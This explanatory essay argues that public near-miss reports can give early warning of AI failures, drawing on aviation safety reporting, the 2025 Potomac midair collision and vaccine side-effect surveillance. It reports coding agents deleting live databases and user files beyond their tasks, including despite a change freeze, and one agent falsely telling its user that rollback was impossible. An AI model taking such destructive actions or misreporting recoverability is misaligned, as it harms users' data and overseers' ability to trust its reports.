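# Near-miss reports from the public as an early warning of AI failures

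## Near misses and what must go right for a report to give warning

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck, a safeguard or someone stepping in. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect reports of near misses because a fault that does no damage once may kill someone later. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no such system is in wide use for AI. But users of AI products describe failures in public, and some of those failures were near misses.

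One near miss happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the company Replit. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or using websites, to complete a task.) Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent at first told Lemkin that a rollback (returning to an earlier saved state) would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, but Lemkin did not know about it.

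Lemkin posted about the incident on X as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there two days after the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was now automatically separating the database developers experiment on from the one customers depend on, had improved its rollback system, and was building a mode in which the agent could plan without making changes.

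### Near miss, hazard, incident

The most widely used definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined in the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The paper explicitly classes near misses as hazards.

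That uses one word for both dangerous conditions and events that stop short of serious harm. An agent with permission to delete a live database is dangerous even if it never deletes anything, but there is nothing for a witness to report until it deletes the database and someone has to restore the data from a backup. It helps to use "hazard" for a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet, "near miss" for an event that stopped short of serious harm, and "incident" for an event in which harm occurred.

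The line between an incident and a near miss is still unclear. Lemkin lost time and some faith in the product, and Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property, so the deletion was arguably a small incident as well as a near miss for a much larger one. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories and labels them automatically. Its entry on the deletion, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), classes the event as an incident because of "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists significant data loss, but notes that the agent's false statement about rollback delayed recovery. It is sensible to call an event a near miss whenever serious harm could easily have followed but did not, even if some lesser harm did.

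Other bodies use the word "incident" more loosely. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2020) explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but the same fire is an accident if it burns them in the process. An aviation "incident" is therefore close to what others call a near miss. The database accepts both harm and "near harm". Most legal definitions of reportable incidents are narrower and require harm to have already happened. Sidhu and colleagues list the line between near miss and incident among the field's open problems. Where that line falls affects what gets recorded, because a catalogue that accepts only harm will omit the earlier near misses that could have given warning.

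### The same failure, again

A report of a single deleted database is useful as a warning when it reveals a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. In the Replit case, an agent destroyed data that its task gave it no reason to destroy, and this failure recurred. The AI Incident Database's editors linked the case to another from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a sequence of commands. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude wiped William Baude's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox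 and publicised the episode as a warning to others.

The most damaging of these cases with a full public account is that of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes how a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment in April 2026 when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. This erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume in about nine seconds. The disruption lasted some 30 hours. Railway had separate off-site disaster backups, and it restored the data within half an hour once its chief executive and PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, were in touch. Railway then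 changed the old delete function that the agent had used so that deletions take effect only after a delay.

Lead time is the time between the first usable report of a failure mode and the first serious harm from it. About nine months passed between Lemkin's posts and the PocketOS outage, which is the lead time if 30 hours of disruption for rental companies counts as serious harm. If only permanent loss counts, PocketOS was another near miss and the lead time was longer. The public warning did not prevent the outage. Replit had separated its test databases from its live ones, but another company's agent crossed the same kind of boundary on a different host.

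### Five steps from failure to fix

For a report to prevent harm, five things have to happen:

1. The failure occurs at least once before it causes serious harm.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person reports it.
4. An analyst sees that the report belongs to a pattern.
5. Someone able to fix the problem acts.

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded (an invented figure, and probably too high), all of them would succeed about a third of the time.

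The Replit case passed most of these steps easily, for reasons that will not always hold. An empty database is hard to overlook, but an agent that altered one figure in a thousand might go unnoticed for months. Lemkin also had an audience and a habit of posting, whereas many people would have restored the data and gone back to work without telling anyone. Masad had strong commercial reasons to reply quickly. The editors of a database built from volunteers' submissions then had to recognise that two companies' products had failed in the same way. That database groups repeat events as "variants" only when they share the same causes, harms and AI system, so the PocketOS deletion would not be a variant of Lemkin's despite the shared failure mode. Acting on a pattern that spans companies is harder still, because no single company can fix it.

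### What a count of reports can mean

Suppose reports of some failure double in a month. It is tempting to conclude that the system has become twice as dangerous. A simple identity shows why that does not follow:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

The number of reports is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate per use, the share of failures noticed, and the share of noticed failures reported. Suppose a coding agent is used 50 million times a month and fails 20 times per million uses, or 1,000 times a month. If users notice 40% of those failures and report 5% of the ones they notice, they file 20 reports. Doubling any one of these factors would raise the total to 40.

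| What doubles | Uses | Failures per million uses | Failures | Share noticed | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| Uses | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 40% | 5% | 40 |
| Failure rate | 50 million | 40 | 2,000 | 40% | 5% | 40 |
| Share noticed | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 40 |
| Share reported | 50 million | 20 | 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 40 |

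The agent has become less reliable only if the failure rate has doubled. If uses double, more people are in danger, but each use is as safe as before. If the share noticed or the share reported doubles, the failures themselves haven't changed; perhaps a news story made people look harder or report more readily, which is known as stimulated reporting. The factors can also rise together, and a 19% increase in each of the four is enough to double the count. They can also offset each other: if the failure rate doubles while users, tired of complaining, report half as often, the count stays at 20 and doesn't show the deterioration.

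Turning a count of reports into a rate requires a denominator, the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same separation with three factors: how readily people observe and report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often harm occurs per use. They recommend comparing trends, because a constant bias cancels out. In the example above, if the shares noticed and reported stay constant while reports double and uses grow by half, the failure rate has risen by a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). But outsiders seldom know how much people use a given AI system, and publicity can change the reporting share within days.

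Entries in an incident database can represent very different numbers of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The estimate grew far more than the number of entries because some entries describe one person and others draw on statements about whole groups of users.

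Low reporting is less of a problem for spotting a new failure mode than for measuring one. In the invented example, people report only 2% of failures (40% × 5%), yet with 1,000 failures a month at least one report is almost certain. The number of harmless failures for each serious one matters more. If one failure in 1,000 causes serious harm, and failures are independent of one another, the chance that a report of a harmless failure comes before the first serious harm is about 95%. At one in 100 it is about 66%, and at one in 10 about 15%. These chances are for a single report, which an analyst may well ignore, and they fall if the analyst waits for three or four similar ones.

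The identity also leaves out false positives, which are reports or alarms that point to a failure that did not occur. In October 2026 the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a competition show, vanished weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed the claim, made by sources who had spoken to the newspaper Aftonbladet, that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, noted that a backup had also failed, and the premiere slipped to 2027. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", a denial covered by Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. If TV4 is right, the edit was lost but AI did not cause the loss. The story was easy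 to believe because agents had already deleted other people's work. A well-known failure mode attracts false reports as well as true ones, and if ten false reports arrived alongside the 20 true reports in the example, the count would rise by half with no increase in failures.

### Who reports, and what to ask

Four kinds of people can report an AI failure. Ordinary users, like Lemkin, Crane and Baude, chose the product and see what it does to their own work. Bystanders didn't choose to use the system but are affected by it, such as someone who booked a car through a rental firm that runs on PocketOS. Volunteer investigators, including many contributors to the AI Incident Database, don't work for the developer but look for failures or gather other people's accounts of them. Company staff work for the developer and can consult its logs, which record how the system is used and how it behaves.

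Members of the public, whether users, bystanders or volunteers, cannot see the developer's logs, so they rarely know the denominator for a failure rate. They also generally have no obligation to report anything. Staff are much better placed to report, but public reports are still useful, partly because automated monitoring misses things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those humans may include the providers' own engineers, so the figure does not measure the public's contribution alone. The stronger reason is that some harm happens outside the logs, such as in a user's life after the conversation has ended, and the developer learns of it only if somebody reports it.

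Reports from the public have to be judged case by case on whether they can reveal how AI systems fail before anyone is badly hurt. The judgment depends on who saw the failure, who received the report, how long before serious harm it came, and what was done with it. In the Replit case, a user saw the failure and the report reached the chief executive through X. It came about nine months before serious harm if the PocketOS outage counts as such, and longer if it does not. The report led to a set of repairs at one company. Aviation has had far longer to work on getting a pilot's account of a close call to people who can act on it across a whole industry.

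## Pilots' confidential reports and the 2025 collision at Washington's Reagan airport

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

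The United pilots had reported their near miss. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), their airline had recently started a programme for anonymous safety reports, and it warned its other pilots about the confusing approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, also learned of the incident, but nobody had a dependable way to warn pilots at other airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, later wrote that open reporting and an investigation might have spread the message in time. US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* reprints that passage and the finding that TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach".

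### A reporting system that the regulator does not run

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA, the US space agency, receives and analyses the reports. The FAA recognised that its role in fining pilots and suspending their licences would discourage people from trusting the programme, as the pilots' association AOPA explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

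The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. Anyone can file one, on paper or online, and the form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Those reports are not confidential, and NASA sends them, with names, to the FAA and to the Justice Department or the NTSB. With any other report, analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. If the information is urgent, NASA promptly sends the anonymised version to the FAA and others who need it.

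The receipt can save a pilot from a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and find the pilot at fault. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence, and the pilot must have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the report as evidence in an enforcement case, except for crimes and accidents.

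The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. When a report points to a fixable hazard, they alert the organisation responsible. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the programme does not verify reports and leaves investigation to the proper authorities. Under 20% of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

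By April 2026, the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers. NASA sent 36 alerts that month. In March 1996 the system received 2,568 reports, and more flights and easier filing could account for much of the growth since then.

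Some alerts lead to visible repairs. NASA (2021) describes an airport that dimmed its runway lights after a report that they were spoiling pilots' night vision. In another case, a pilot reported wings oscillating on an aircraft with add-on wingtips, and the FAA searched its records and found about 40 similar events. NASA says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

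The United near miss was an ideal warning because the TWA crew later made the same error. More generally, safety researchers' common-cause hypothesis is that near misses and serious accidents have the same kinds of causes, so removing the causes of near misses also prevents accidents.

The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance official, who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers treated this ratio as a law and tried to prevent deaths by reducing small mishaps. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, objected that nobody could find the records behind the ratio and that Heinrich's account of them changed between editions. There is also no reason to expect the same ratio for every hazard. Falls from roofs kill far more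 often than slips in corridors, and a company can halve its slips without making work on roofs any safer.

The hypothesis does not depend on the ratio. In *Accident versus near miss causation*, Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) argued that earlier researchers had confused the two and so had tested the wrong thing. They classified the causes of events on UK railways into 21 types, using the scheme of the railways' confidential reporting system, and compared how often each type appeared in events that injured or killed someone, events that caused only damage, and near misses. The proportions differed significantly for only three types.

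Wright and van der Schaaf called this qualified support, which seems about right. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 21 comparisons, but a test can easily miss a real difference when a cause appears in only a few events. The result also comes from one industry, where experts had decades of experience classifying what goes wrong.

### Reading a near miss as a success

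Even if a near miss has the same causes as an accident, people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but those who read about the lucky escape judged the manager much more like one who had succeeded than one who had failed.

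In another experiment, people operating an imaginary Mars rover decided whether to drive on with a 95% chance of a severe storm. Driving through such a storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of them drove on, compared with 13% of those who had no such history. Both groups agreed on the odds, but the people who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with the risk.

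*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became more cautious when an account of a near miss made clear how close they had come to disaster, and less cautious when it conveyed only that they had escaped. Most of the choices studied were hypothetical, and the participants had little at stake. Washington's air traffic system is a real case in which professionals repeatedly escaped disaster over many years.

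### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National airport. All 67 people aboard died. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the river that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a landing jet, and closer if it strayed over the water. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that they could see the jet and had asked to stay clear of it by eye, which is known as visual separation.

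Jets and helicopters had been passing close to each other there for years. The investigators collected the evidence from several systems, each covering a different period:

| Source of data on helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport | Period | Close encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, data-sharing programme |
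| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic staff, data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic staff, data-sharing programme |
| Reports to ASRS | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Airliners' collision-warning systems | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 traffic warnings, 78 instructions to climb or descend | Airlines, data-sharing programme |
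| Radar | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA air traffic staff, data-sharing programme |

The figure of 15,214 became the best known. FlightGlobal reported it in March 2025 alongside a remark by Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system". The final report shows that it is a count from radar. It covers every time a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which happened in 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in that period. Many of the helicopter pilots may have been keeping clear by eye, as the rules allowed. In 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The number of airline pilots' reports was also 85, by coincidence.

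The share of close encounters that pilots reported depends on the definition of a close encounter. Pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month, which is fewer than one for every 200 encounters in the wider radar count but about two for every three in the narrower one. Deciding which comparison is fairer would require matching reports to radar tracks, but the NTSB received only anonymised summaries of the reports. The definition also affects any comparison with Heinrich's ratio, because the radar data gives either 15,214 or 85 close encounters for the single collision that followed.

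Radar showed how often aircraft came close, but pilots and controllers could explain why. Controllers told ASRS how hard it was for one person to handle both helicopters and aeroplanes, as one was doing on the night of the collision. One pilot bound for runway 33 reported that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aeroplane and then seemed to turn right into its path. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot approaching the airport from the other direction got an alert about a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw it, received no warning from controllers, and suggested separating helicopters and aeroplanes better.

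### Why the warnings changed so little

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach, according to former members. The NTSB found no documents recording the request or any reply. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. In 2022 the group proposed marking three danger spots, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office refused because that term was for places on the ground.

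The 2013 near miss came more than eleven years before the collision. People had noticed the failure, reported it and recognised the pattern, but nobody with the power to move the route acted. After the collision, the FAA took the relevant stretch of Route 4 off its charts in about six weeks.

FAA managers had most of the data but did not see the risk in it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which gave Congress the investigators' analysis, reports that an automated system had flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but a close pass under visual separation could comply with every rule. They also did not normally search the voluntary reports. Homendy's analysis also fits the Mars rover experiment.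 Visual separation had "repeatedly worked as expected", which made it harder for a busy controller to notice when it was failing.

Comparing airports would not have revealed the danger either. Aeroplanes near Reagan received 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, which placed the airport 114th out of 257. But the equipment does not issue those instructions below about 900 feet, and the conflict between Route 4 and runway 33 occurred below that height.

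Other organisations had even less information. PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and its own alarm data, but it had no access to the radar counts. The Army took no part in the data-sharing programme and did not routinely examine flight data from its helicopters. Pilots in the brigade that operated the helicopter filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Investigators found that frontline staff there felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, so freedom from punishment was evidently not enough to produce reports. Many helicopter crews may not have known there was anything to report, because a helicopter without collision-warning equipment can set off an airliner's alarm without the helicopter's pilots noticing. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures.

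Controllers at the airport said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting system, but some other FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause first faulted the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the route and the available data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about errors in their altimeters. The NTSB listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor. Its 50 recommendations included asking the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly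 tell everyone involved in one.

### More danger or more reporting?

Hospitals have the same trouble interpreting near-miss counts. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, proposes a three-level framework called NM³ for telling a real rise in risk from a rise in reporting. At the first level a hospital divides its near misses by patient-days, so that a busier month does not look like a more dangerous one. The second uses a denominator suited to each department, such as doses dispensed in the pharmacy. At the third level the hospital weights each near miss by how bad the outcome could have been, and tracks how many led to a change within 90 days and how many of those changes lasted to 180 days. Managers then compare the trend in near misses with other evidence:

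| Near misses reported | Compared with | As'ad's likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Harm flat or falling | Staff are catching and reporting more |
| Rising | Total reports flat | Detection has improved in some departments |
| Rising | Total reports rising | Reporting is more open, but the system may be under strain |
| Falling | Harm falling | Staff may have stopped reporting |
| Flat | Harm flat | Conditions are stable, or detection has stopped improving |

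The framework identifies real changes with control charts, which mark how far a rate can stray from its average by chance. As'ad's worked example, with invented figures, has 10 near misses in a quarter with 50,000 patient-days. If 10 is the average and the events are independent, the usual limits are 10 ± 3√10, or roughly 1 to 19. Reports would have to double before the chart flagged a change, and real hospital data often varies more than this and needs wider limits. The example also has 50 harmful incidents, five times the number of near misses. Heinrich's ratio would predict ten uninjured cases for each injury, so a count like this mostly reflects how seldom staff report events that hurt nobody.

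NM³ is a conceptual proposal that As'ad based on earlier research and did not test on real hospital data. Checking near misses against harm also works badly for rare disasters. The radar data for Reagan airport runs to the end of 2024, and throughout that time no airliner collided with a helicopter there. If a manager had seen near misses rise while harm stayed flat, that pattern would have matched the most reassuring row of the NM³ table. Radar was the better check in Washington because it recorded encounters whether or not anyone reported them.

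Aviation analysts are cautious for similar reasons. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) programme for smaller operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists seasonal variation, safer flying and lower participation as possible explanations. ACSF's *ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but not yet how much it has changed.

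### What AI could copy

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. Catalogues of AI incidents depend on news stories, which usually appear after the harm. Shrishak wants incentives for insiders to share near misses, as pilots and controllers do, including how someone prevented the harm. In AI, these insiders are the companies and people who develop, design and deploy the systems.

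Most people who use AI are in a different position from pilots. A pilot has trained for years to know what a normal approach looks like, has instruments that show the other aircraft's height, and can say which procedure went wrong. Someone who gets a fluent but false answer from a chatbot may not realise that anything has failed. The pilot also has a licence to protect, which makes a NASA receipt worth having. An ordinary user faces no penalty that a regulator could waive, so the main incentive behind ASRS doesn't apply to them. A doctor who uses an AI tool at work is much more like a pilot, because they have the expertise to spot an error and a licence to protect.

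Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at reporting in nine industries and found that a single system rarely both teaches lessons and holds people accountable, because people won't report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that AI may need a confidential channel like the one Shrishak describes and a separate one where citizens' reports can trigger audits. They also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people, since knowledge of AI failures is scattered. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different jobs in aviation, and in one emergency-department study, patients and their families also helped identify incidents.

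Reports from the public would benefit from an independent body to receive them, the removal of names, and analysts who know the field, whatever incentive persuades people to file them. Other records, like the radar data in aviation, would still be needed to show how common a reported failure is. For an AI system, these would usually be the developer's logs, at least for failures that leave a trace in them. The developer is then in much the same position as the FAA before the collision, because it holds the records that could answer the question and decides whether to look.

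## Finding side effects in voluntary reports on drugs and vaccines

Drug regulators, like aviation analysts, depend on people who choose to report, and they seldom know how many people took a drug. They therefore look for patterns in the reports first, then check any suspicious pattern against medical records that show both who took the drug and who fell ill. Most of the reports describe illness or injury, so they are reports of incidents, not near misses. The warning comes too late for the patients in the first reports, but it can protect people who would have taken the drug later.

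### How patients and doctors report

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 and at first took reports only from health professionals. The agency piloted patient reporting in 2005 and formally opened the scheme to patients in 2008. Drug companies are legally required to report serious reactions. According to the MHRA, the scheme had collected more than 1.3 million reports by November 2025, and the public had become its largest group of contributors.

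Patients can file a Yellow Card online, in an app, by phone, by email or by post, and some clinicians can file one from their work software. Reporters do not have to prove that the medicine caused the problem. In *The Yellow Card scheme*, the MHRA asks for reports of all serious suspected reactions to established medicines, even if the reaction is well known. It asks for reports of every suspected reaction to new medicines under extra monitoring, which carry an inverted black triangle on their leaflets.

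The scheme also covers medical devices, and for these it does accept near misses. The government's page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014) asks people to report a device that has injured someone "or almost injured" them, or has led to a wrong diagnosis. MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* counts software, apps and artificial intelligence as medical devices. A patient or doctor in the UK who catches a dangerous error by an AI diagnostic tool can therefore already report it to the scheme.

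In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can submit a report. According to the VAERS website, the law requires health professionals to report certain events, and manufacturers must report every adverse event they learn of. The reports record the vaccine, the dates of vaccination and illness, and the patient's medical history. Staff try to get more information about the serious cases.

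CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* lists several of the system's limits. Most reported events turn out to be unrelated to the vaccine, publicity can raise the number of reports, and the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable. A jump in the public data can also be misleading. In May 2025, CDC and FDA began publishing follow-up reports about the same patient and dose, which they had previously left out of the public files, so the files grew even though the added reports described no new events.

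A current dispute in the US involves the same problem. In October 2026 the health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. Jake Scott, a physician, objected in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Scott wants VAERS to be easier to use, but argues that the payments would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rose. He also cites a case from 1999 in which a few unpaid reports were enough to signal a problem.

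### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it led to about 50,000 hospital admissions and 20 deaths a year in the United States, and about 600,000 deaths a year worldwide. The first licensed vaccine against it was Wyeth's RotaShield, which the FDA approved on 31 August 1998.

Trials of rotavirus vaccines gave a faint warning before approval. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily have produced that difference. Investigators later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so only one or two would have been expected in trials of that size. Even so, the manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert, and VAERS had a search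 term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) describes the 15 reports of intussusception in infants given RotaShield that VAERS had received by 7 July 1999. Thirteen of the infants fell ill after their first dose, and 12 of the 15 fell ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel, and surgeons removed 18 centimetres of bowel from one of them. All 15 recovered.

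Some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC worked out how many cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose. Hospital records from New York showed a rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years before the vaccine existed. (An infant-year is one infant observed for a year, or 52 infants for a week each.) Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June. One week for each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years, which would produce about 15 cases at the New York rate. CDC put the range at 14 to 16.

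VAERS had 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than chance would produce. But CDC knew that doctors and parents report only some of what they see. If they had reported half the cases, the true number would have been 22. The cases also clustered suspiciously in the first week after a dose, which coincidental cases would not do.

Two other sources could supply the missing denominator. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health-care organisation, had records of both vaccinations and hospital visits. Researchers found nine cases there, three in vaccinated infants. The rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 in infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50, because only one infant had fallen ill within that week. Minnesota's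 health department found five vaccinated infants among 18 cases and calculated a rate of 292 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose.

Neither study could rule out chance, but the results of both were consistent with the VAERS reports. On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a short delay would do little harm and CDC could act on weak evidence while it waited for better evidence.

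Better evidence came from an investigation across 19 states, described in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, which had already begun on 27 May, when VAERS had only nine reports. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* summarises the findings of this and a second large study. The risk of intussusception rose to between 20 and 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose and to between three and seven times after the second, but did not rise after the third.

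Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999, and a week later CDC's advisory committee on vaccines withdrew its recommendation. The pause had come seven weeks after the investigation began, and the committee's decision came 14 weeks after the pause. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did far more damage. The reports had established a reason to investigate, but they could not settle whether the vaccine's benefits were worth the risk.

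### A ratio that needs no count of users

CDC could estimate the expected number of cases because the manufacturer knew how many doses it had shipped. For many drugs and nearly all AI systems, outsiders have no such figure. Disproportionality analysis doesn't need one, because it checks whether a particular kind of report makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

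In an invented AI example, a public reporting scheme has 1,000 reports about Model X, of which 30 concern unauthorised deletion of data. It has 20,000 reports about all other models, of which 100 concern such deletion.

| | Deletion reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

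proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

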